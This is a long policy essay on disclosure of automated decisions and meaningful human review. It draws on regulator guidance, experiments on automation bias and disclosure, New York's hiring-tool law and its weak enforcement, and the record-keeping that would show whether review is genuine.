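Disclosure could increase or reduce requests for human review. People who learn that software refused them may suspect that it missed something and ask for a person. Others may not ask because they assume that a computer is impartial, or that another computer will handle the appeal. Any extra requests could come mainly from people the software was right to refuse, which would give reviewers more work without correcting many mistakes.

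Existing data can't show whether telling people that a decision was automated changes how many of them ask for a review. TikTok labels most of its decisions as automated and Facebook doesn't, but the two platforms also differ in their users, their rules and how they handle complaints.

A direct test would give every refused person the same reasons and the same way to appeal, but tell only a random half that software had made the decision. If 10% would normally appeal, a test with about 4,000 people in each group would have a good chance of detecting a rise to 12%. Facebook removes more than 100,000 items on an average day in the EU, so it could recruit that many people within hours. It couldn't lawfully withhold the software's role from EU users, but it could compare a prominent notice with a less prominent one, or run the full experiment where no law requires disclosure.

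The researchers would also need independent experts to check a random sample of all the refusals, including those that nobody challenged. They could then see whether the notice prompted people who had been wrongly refused to appeal, and how many of them still did not.

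## Whether the human reviewer exercises independent judgement

A request for review can reach an employee who confirms whatever the software decided. Regulators have described what a reviewer needs in order to reach a different decision, and researchers have tested how often people do so.

### What a reviewer needs

Samir, the imaginary driver whose account software suspended because he took a detour around a closed road, shows why each requirement matters.

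The employee who reviews Samir's suspension needs information beyond the fraud warning. In its final guidance, published in July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm didn't use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. In Samir's case, those factors would include the road closure.

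The reviewer also needs time. According to Privacy-Web's *Consultatie betekenisvolle menselijke tussenkomst bij algoritmische besluitvorming*, the Dutch authority warned during its consultation that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the result. Reading Samir's message, opening the trip record and checking a map might take ten minutes, but an employee with a target of 60 cases an hour has an average of one minute for each.

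In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO, the British regulator, asks for reviewers who understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and who have the discretion to alter the decision. For example, an employee who knows that the software often mistakes detours for fraud will look for a detour, but can't correct the mistake if only a manager can restore the account.

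Finally, the reviewer must be able to disagree without being punished for it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, covered this in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), reviewers should be able to act independently "without fear of repercussions". A manager can take away that freedom without forbidding disagreement, for instance by asking staff for a written justification only when they overrule the software.

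The ICO expects reviewers to apply its criteria to every decision about a person. If a platform's staff check 50 of 1,000 suspensions, the other 950 are still solely automated. People who designed the system or entered the data don't count as reviewers. A decision falls outside the rules on automation only if the reviewer is also involved before the organisation applies it, while they can still change it.

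The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a similar position in September 2026. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it wrote, "The mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". Crick (2026) explains in *Human rights in the loop* that the committee wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a chief scientific adviser in the British government who was writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need the practical power to act on that view in the time available.

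British law already requires meaningful human involvement, but the detailed criteria are still unsettled. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government made no commitments by the deadline for answering the committee.

### Signing off in bulk

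Most organisations that use AI believe they check its output properly. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites research in which 84% of British organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its output, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight.

When the ICO examined how employers use automated recruitment tools, most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates themselves. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

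In the ICO's case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the red rejections are solely automated, although the manager issues them.

Two people who apply for the same job can therefore get different treatment in law as well as in practice, because only the red candidate's rejection falls under the rules on automated decisions. The shortcut makes sense for an employer with 500 applicants and five vacancies, which loses little by missing one good candidate, but most of the harm falls on that candidate. The ICO didn't name the employers or say how many worked this way, so we can't tell from its findings how common the practice is.

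In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged the claims because the test or treatment wasn't listed as a match for the diagnosis. At that rate, 300,000 rejections take 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours if each took five minutes.

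Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures, used simple sorting technology rather than AI, and denied nobody care because it checked claims only after treatment. That last point is fair, but patients can still be left with the bill. Whether the software used AI matters little to the quality of the review, since no doctor can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Reading the files might have changed few results if Cigna's list was right, but doctors who don't open them can't discover the cases in which the list was wrong.

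### Following too much and overriding too much

Even a conscientious reviewer with enough time may follow a wrong recommendation. One reason for this automation bias is that the recommendation changes what the reviewer looks for. Someone who sees the word "fraud" before opening Samir's trip record will tend to read the detour as evidence of it. Another reason is that checking rarely turns up an error. If 95 of every 100 warnings are correct, a reviewer who investigates all of them finds only five mistakes, and may start to skim.

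Training people to use AI doesn't necessarily prevent them from being misled by its errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors who had taken a course on AI to diagnose written cases with advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Their average score for diagnostic reasoning was about 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice contained no deliberate errors.

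The opposite mistake is to override good recommendations, which researchers call algorithm aversion. People may do this because they have seen the system fail, trust their own impressions more, or dislike what it recommends.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a large experiment run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In the first stage, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted how well an applicant would do.

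The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had actually performed. About a third decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest saw those of a "fair" AI that ignored both. Everyone with an AI knew which kind they had, and the researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

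The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, despite the warning, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly more often than chance.

The recommendations still affected who got chosen. Professionals deciding alone somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI, they no longer did, and with the generic AI, which favoured men, they discriminated against women. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants. The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias, partly because the professionals overrode it in favour of the kinds of people they preferred.

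Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That fits the low rate of agreement but understates the generic AI's influence, because the professionals rejected many of its recommendations and still ended up sharing some of its bias. A high override rate therefore wouldn't prove that a company's reviewers exercise independent judgement, since the AI could be influencing them in the same way.

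In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests above their own view of what was fair. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and said they rarely found out whether a decision had been right. Their loyalty to their employer matters for review rights because the reviewer usually works for the organisation that refused the customer. An employee can be independent of the software and still be reluctant to reverse a decision that saves the employer money.

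The experiment is clearly limited, because the task was adding up numbers rather than a real job, and the professionals saw short profiles of strangers they would never manage. But other work also suggests that people struggle to spot bad advice. Walter (2023) cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes another experiment, in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

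But the same article mentions research in which child welfare specialists corrected erroneous algorithmic advice. They may have done better because they knew the work and had information about the families that the algorithm lacked, whereas participants in online experiments usually have only the information the algorithm has.

### Human, AI and both together

The researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms, and in 2022 he challenged the assumption behind laws on human review that adding a person makes decisions better. According to Crick's summary, Green argued that the policies often gave people tasks they could not reliably perform, and that the promise of oversight could give false reassurance about a flawed system.

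In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by accepting every recommendation from either AI than they did by using their own judgement. Those who had an AI's help earned no more than those who had none.

The researchers didn't test their models on a separate group of applicants, so the AI's advantage may be overstated. Anyone who maximised their earnings by following the generic AI would also have discriminated against women and Italians, so a lawful employer could not simply adopt the most accurate predictions.

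Broader evidence supports this. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments comparing people, AI systems and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Combining them tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023. AI has improved a great deal since, so a person who makes the final decision is now more likely to be worse at the task than the AI, at least when both have the same information.

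Human review can still be useful when it happens on request rather than in every case. Suppose software refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and a reviewer reverses 60% of the wrong refusals but also 10% of the correct ones. Reviewing every case would reverse 60 wrong refusals and 90 correct ones. If only 100 people ask for a review, and half of them were wrongly refused, the same reviewer would reverse 30 wrong refusals and 5 correct ones.

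| | Wrong refusals corrected | Correct refusals reversed | Total errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Review of all 1,000 refusals | 60 | 90 | 130 |
| Review of 100 requests | 30 | 5 | 75 |

Reviewing everything makes the decisions less accurate overall, because there are so many correct refusals to get wrong. If *w* is the share of reviewed refusals that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *m* the share of correct refusals that the reviewer mistakenly reverses, review reduces errors only when

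*cw* > *m*(1 − *w*)

With this reviewer, more than about 14% of the refusals under review have to be wrong. People who ask for a review probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the share of wrong refusals is more likely to exceed that threshold when people request the review.

Counting errors also gives both kinds equal weight, though one is often worse than the other. The clothes shop loses $120 if it mistakenly refunds a coat, but Samir may lose his livelihood if a platform wrongly upholds his suspension. A lawmaker could reasonably accept several undeserved reversals to prevent one wrongful suspension, in which case even reviewing all 1,000 cases might be worthwhile.

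### Reasons for review besides accuracy

People may want a human to hear them even if software would decide more accurately. Hearing them sometimes also improves the decision because they bring new facts, but a person isn't always needed for that. Maria, the refused loan applicant, could upload her payslip and have the bank's software recalculate her score. Samir needs a person more than she does because his explanation involves a closed road, which the software may have no field to record.

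Discretion can justify departing from a rule that the software applied correctly. For example, a benefits office might follow the rule and refuse a claim that arrived two days late because the claimant had spent the week in hospital. An experiment that scored decisions against the rule would count an exception for that person as an error, but most people would call it good judgement.

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews saw their own value as the ability to assess a candidate's particular situation. Their choices in the experiment show the danger of this discretion, because a reviewer who can make an exception for someone in hospital can also prefer a candidate from their own country. A reviewer with wide discretion should therefore have to record reasons that someone else can check.

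Another argument for human review is that a person can be held responsible for the result. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a university timetable with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser missed an invalid course, and either the adviser or an AI assistant then corrected the mistake. Participants trusted the adviser less after a mistake, even though they always ended up with a valid timetable. When the AI made the correction, their trust in the AI did not increase.

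Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that people still hold the human responsible when AI contributes to the outcome. But they measured trust and willingness to use the adviser again, which isn't quite the same as measuring blame. The stakes were also lower than in a dispute over a loan or a job.

Holding the reviewer responsible can also be unfair. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes arrangements in which a person only monitors a system, acts once at the end, or works with it throughout, and warns against making that person a scapegoat. When an employee has ten seconds per case and no power to refuse, the managers who set that pace should answer for the outcome instead.

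A human's involvement can also reassure people without improving the advice or decision they receive. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment with a large German savings bank, in which some customers received investment advice from an AI and others received advice on which a human banker had the final say. The banker's involvement did not make the advice worse. It made customers more likely to follow the advice, particularly on riskier investments, but apparently not because they thought it was more accurate. Following the advice more often helped these customers because the advice was good, but a human's name on a bad refusal could just as easily persuade someone not to challenge it.

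### Changes that made a difference

One promising change is to have reviewers form a view before they see the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists, who read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, and they didn't take longer.

But answering first made the radiologists less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. So they became more independent without clearly becoming more accurate. That could still suit an appeal, where the purpose is to get a fresh decision. The employee handling Samir's case could read his message and the trip record, write down a provisional view, and only then open the fraud score.

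Software can also help decide where human attention should go. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 women, AI sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest risk, with the AI marking suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In results published in 2025, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, compared with 5.0 in the other group. They also did 44% fewer readings with AI support, and false alarms barely increased.

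The hiring managers in the ICO's case study also let software direct their attention, with much worse results for the candidates ranked lowest. In Sweden, a specialist still read every scan, including those the AI rated safe. In radiology, later tests also show whether a suspected cancer was real, a check that most refusals lack.

Feedback might give other reviewers something similar. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's own summary of its experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. The recommendation is based on what the professionals asked for, but the experiment didn't test such feedback. Explanations by themselves look less promising. Both AIs in the experiment showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, and the professionals who used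 them did no better than those working alone.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) advises organisations to match oversight to the risk, with more formal and robust checks where a decision could do serious harm. Walter goes further and would rely on human oversight only where evidence shows that it prevents harm in the particular case.

An organisation could collect that evidence fairly cheaply. It could mix old cases whose correct outcome it already knows into the reviewers' normal work, without identifying them, and make sure no real customer is affected. If the reviewers reverse 120 of 200 wrong refusals and 20 of 200 correct ones, they perform like the reviewers in the example above and should concentrate on the people who appeal. If they reverse only 5 of the 200 wrong refusals, customers who ask for a human review are getting little more than a repeat of the software's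 decision.

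## How organisations respond to disclosure and review duties

An employer can post every notice that a rule requires, appoint a reviewer and write a policy, and still turn away the same people for the same reasons. Researchers have offered three explanations for this kind of ritual compliance. One attributes the problem to the courts, another to the people who receive disclosures, and the third to the people who make them.

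### Structures that courts accept

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers reacted to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but said little about what an employer had to do to comply. Employers wrote anti-discrimination policies, opened equal opportunity offices and set up grievance procedures, which lawyers and personnel managers spread as good practice. Judges then came to treat the existence of these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Edelman and four colleagues, analysed more than 1,000 federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges deferred to such structures more often over time.

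If Edelman is right, the organisations that a law is supposed to control end up deciding what it means. This could happen with California's AB 1609, because a company shows good faith by adopting reasonable standards. If most large companies settle on the same staffing formula, a court may accept it as reasonable no matter how long customers wait.

However, some structures do change outcomes. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training made little difference to who became a manager, but workplaces that made a specific person or committee responsible for results had broader gains. Courts can also check whether a structure works in practice, as the Amsterdam appeal judges did with Uber's reviewers. Edelman's evidence comes from American employment cases, and European judges applying the GDPR may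 be harder to satisfy.

### Notices that nobody uses

Disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good", wrote the law professor Omri Ben-Shahar (2014) in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of his book of the same name with fellow law professor Carl Schneider. People skip the fine print and click through the terms, and lawmakers respond to each failure by requiring more disclosure. In *Response to Disclosurites*, a later reply to their critics, the two urged scholars to offer lawmakers alternatives that address the underlying problems more directly.

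This criticism applies only partly to a one-line AI notice, which anyone can read in two seconds. Readers still have to work out what to do with the notice, and the experiments on reliance suggest that most people do nothing different.

A disclosure can change how a company behaves even if no customer reads it. In *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, the law professor Richard Craswell distinguishes disclosures meant to help consumers choose among existing products from those meant to push sellers to improve their products. An essay in The Regulatory Review gives the example of rollover ratings for sport utility vehicles. To comply, carmakers had to measure how easily their vehicles tipped over. Over time, they improved the measurement and adopted industry standards to address the problem. The ratings were not the only cause of improvement, since there were other changes, including a later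 federal requirement for electronic stability control.

The rollover example suggests that disclosure changes a company's behaviour only if the company can improve what is disclosed, as a carmaker can improve a bad rating. A company that has to say "this is an AI" can improve on that statement only by hiring people. A published figure for wrongful refusals would be more like a rollover rating, because the company could reduce it.

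### Advisers who disclose and then exaggerate

Disclosure can also make the discloser behave worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. According to Cain's dissertation, the subjects were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers randomly assigned each student to be an estimator or an adviser. Estimators guessed the value of six jars and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers got a closer look at each jar and suggested a value to the estimators.

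The experiment had three conditions. In one, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and estimators learned about this conflict of interest in only one of them.

Advisers exaggerated more when estimators knew about the advisers' conflict of interest. Estimators allowed for bias, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Disclosure therefore raised advisers' earnings and lowered estimators' earnings.

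Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, give two reasons why an adviser might do this. The adviser may inflate the advice because they expect the listener to discount it. Or the adviser may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has had fair warning, which they call moral licensing. Their follow-up experiments strongly supported moral licensing but gave mixed support for the first explanation, because some advisers toned down their advice for fear that listeners would dismiss it.

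Disclosure can also put pressure on the person being advised. In another experiment, people chose between two rolls of a die, one of them clearly worse. When an adviser who stood to gain recommended the worse roll, 52% of people took it if they didn't know about the adviser's interest, and 81% took it if the adviser had disclosed it. Those who were told trusted the advice less, but felt that refusing it would imply the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when they could decide in private or after a delay.

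*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) repeated an earlier finding that advisers can give more biased advice when they have to disclose a conflict of interest. The experiment used 97 pairs of people and a grid of 900 dots, some of them filled in. Advisers who knew how many were filled overstated the number by 92 on average if they had to disclose their conflict, and by 29 if they didn't.

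The researchers then let advisers refuse the conflict of interest, changing nothing else. Without disclosure, 63% of advisers accepted it, compared with 33% when disclosure was compulsory. The share of advisees who got the number right rose from 14% to 35% because more advisers had declined the conflict and gave honest advice. Most of those who declined gave ethical reasons. In a third experiment, compulsory disclosure cut acceptance from 39% to 16%.

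Researchers still disagree about how far the encouraging results apply outside the laboratory. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments where the adviser's lying is unrealistically obvious. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and warn that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse.

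In all these experiments, human advisers disclose a financial interest, which an identity notice does not do. If moral licensing carries over, it would probably affect the staff who build the chatbot. A team that has put "AI can make mistakes" under every answer may feel less obliged to fix the mistakes. Nobody seems to have tested this. The later experiments suggest that it would be better to have companies disclose something they could give up. For example, a shop that had to reveal that its chatbot earned commission on certain products might drop the commission.

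### New York's law on hiring tools

The fullest record of how organisations respond to an AI disclosure duty comes from New York City. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) regulates software that screens people for jobs and promotions, and the city has enforced it since July 2023.

An employer that uses an automated employment decision tool must have an independent auditor examine it for bias every year. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the employer must then publish a summary with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, and the rates at which the tool selected or scored people of each sex and race. The employer must also publish "impact ratios". For example, if a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7.

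American discrimination law has a rule of thumb that a hiring process deserves investigation if one group's selection rate is less than 0.8 times that of the most-selected group. If an employer's ratio is 0.7, New York City's Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish that figure but does not require the employer to act on it, although other discrimination laws still apply.

Employers must also tell applicants who live in the city that they use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics it assesses. They must do so at least ten business days before using it, but a general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an accommodation under other laws, such as those on disability, but employers don't otherwise have to offer an alternative, so most applicants get a notice but no human review. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals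 increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates the law when it describes a right to opt out of the tool.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

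The law applies if an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40% and each of two interviews 30%. It no longer applies if the employer changes the weights to 33% for the score and 34% and 33% for the interviews, even though the software has nearly as much influence as before. The employer decides for itself whether the law applies and doesn't have to tell anyone the weights. Two employers can therefore use identical software on the same applicant, with only one of them owing that person a notice. Rights that apply only to solely automated decisions leave a similar gap.

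### What researchers found at 391 employers

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, sent 155 students to look for the required documents in the autumn of 2023. The students acted like keen job seekers and spent up to half an hour on each employer's website and its pages on two job sites. Across 391 employers, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

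These figures don't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have emailed the notice to applicants, which the students didn't see because they weren't applying for the jobs. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or the law doesn't apply to it. The sample also consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates.

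The researchers then wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Another employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't really covered.

The published audit results look suspiciously good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several audit firms also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

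Organisations have a financial reason to withhold a bad audit. The fine for a first violation is $500, and later ones cost up to $1,500 a day, so a single violation lasting all year could cost at most $547,500. A published ratio of 0.7 could help rejected applicants bring a discrimination case that costs far more.

Wright and colleagues judged that none of the published reports explained enough for a job seeker to decide whether to apply. The journalism professor Hilke Schellmann told SHRM, a human resources association, that the law was "absolutely toothless" because of the discretion it leaves to employers.

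Wright and colleagues are more hopeful. They think the law's most likely benefit is that it makes employers pause to measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. The rollover ratings had the same effect on carmakers, but the evidence here is a handful of replies from employers.

### The comptroller's audit

In a December 2025 audit covering the law's first two years, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective".

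New York City relied on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. State auditors phoned the city's helpline posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

The department had also checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as audit quality and auditor independence. These companies had at least tried to comply publicly, and the count doesn't cover companies that had published nothing.

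The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, including better training and closer checks of published audits. It refused to research why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, however, the comptroller found that the law allows such investigations and that the department rarely conducted them.

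The city's approach may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a more aggressive commissioner, more money and staff, and a new data analysis division, and lists algorithmic decisions among its priorities. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. Even with these changes, employers still decide for themselves whether the existing law covers them, which is its main weakness.

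### Responses to the newer laws

Companies subject to the newer rules on chatbots, human contact and human review have similar choices. The evidence for each is uneven.

| Response | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Deciding that the law doesn't apply | Good, from New York. Most employers that replied to Wright and colleagues said this, though some were probably right. |
| Adding a nominal reviewer | Good evidence that such reviewers exist, from the Amsterdam cases and the ICO's work on recruitment. Little evidence that companies added them to avoid a law. |
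| Making the notice faint or late | Some. Researchers have recorded notices in small type, and New York's hiring notices were hard to find. The loan experiment shows the motive. |
| Letting queues grow | None yet under AB 1609, which takes effect in January 2027. |
| Withdrawing from a market | One employer that stopped using hiring tools for New York jobs. |
| Redesigning the process | Laboratory evidence from Sah and Loewenstein, and the carmakers' example. Very little from AI laws. |

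A slow queue for a human is hard to detect because the company never refuses anyone. Most people who prefer a human say they wouldn't wait more than five minutes, so many of them would give up before anyone answered. A manager who counted only completed conversations might conclude that few customers wanted a human.

The effect of withdrawal is harder to judge. An employer that drops its hiring software can't reject anyone because of a biased algorithm, but nobody has to audit the people who replace it. Wright and colleagues point out that overall discrimination could rise or fall, depending on how those people choose.

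Uber is the closest example of real redesign. The Dutch regulator says the company has stopped the conduct it was fined for, but this followed a long investigation that ended in a very large fine. A notice alone seems unlikely to have had the same effect.

### What an organisation's records can show

Oversight that is only a formality produces the same documents as real oversight, such as a policy, a notice and a named reviewer, but their case records should differ. In this invented example, software at each of two ride-hailing platforms suspends 10,000 drivers over three months.

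| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for review | 60 | 900 |
| Median time a reviewer spends on a case | 20 seconds | 11 minutes |
| Suspensions reversed | 1 | 270 |
| Who can reinstate a driver | A manager in another department | The reviewer |
| Reversals caused by road closures, this quarter and next | Not recorded | 120, then 15 |

Platform B looks much better, but no single row proves it.

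If few drivers request a review, it could mean that the software is usually right, or that drivers can't find the form. The platform could tell these apart by recording how many drivers open the form and give up, and by checking a random sample of the suspensions that nobody challenged.

Reports of review time per case should give the median as well as the average, because a few long reviews can raise the average enough to hide many rushed ones. If a reviewer spends 5 seconds on each of 90 cases and half an hour on each of the other 10, the average is about three minutes but the median is 5 seconds.

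The reversal rate is the easiest figure to misread. Platform A's rate of under 2% might reflect excellent software or a reviewer who agrees with everything, and the hidden test cases described earlier would show which. A very high rate can also hide a problem, because a company that receives few complaints can grant nearly all of them and leave the mistake in place for everyone who didn't complain.

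What happens after a reviewer disagrees with the software shows how much power the reviewer has. Useful records would show how often someone else blocked a refund or reinstatement the reviewer recommended, and how many days passed before the customer got the money or account back. Priya can refund only $50 on a $120 coat, so someone else would often block the refunds she recommends.

The last row of the table matters most because it covers people who never ask for a review. Platform B reversed 120 suspensions that road closures had caused. If 9% of the drivers affected asked for a review, the same rate as among its drivers generally, then about 1,300 were wrongly suspended and about 1,200 of them never asked. Correcting the software protects other drivers from the same mistake, and the platform can search its records and reinstate those it has already suspended. If the same cause led to another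 120 reversals the next quarter, the company would be correcting individual cases without learning from them.

Once a regulator sets a target for any of these measures, organisations can meet it without serving its purpose. For example, reviewers who must spend at least five minutes on a file can leave it open for that long without reading it. New York's impact ratios show the risk of voluntary or poorly enforced publication, since the companies with the worst figures have the most reason not to publish them.

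### Which figures the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring these figures. Online platforms must publish how many complaints they receive, what they decide, the median time they take to decide and how many decisions they reverse. But that time is measured from the complaint to the answer, so a complaint that waits three days and is then reviewed for ten seconds counts as three days.

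American health insurers have to publish how often reviews reverse their decisions for some plans, but not how often people request a review. The GDPR requires neither. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. A regulator could inspect these logs, but deployers don't have to publish them, and the logs may contain little about what the reviewer did.

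Local Law 144 requires employers to publish figures on the tool's selections but not on human review. The Platform Work Directive goes furthest in requiring organisations to learn from mistakes. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, involve workers' representatives in the evaluation, and share the results with them. If a decision has infringed a worker's rights, the platform must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, such as changing or abandoning the system. None of these laws seems to require organisations to publish how long their reviewers spend on a case, or whether reviewers can pay a refund or reinstate an account on their own authority.
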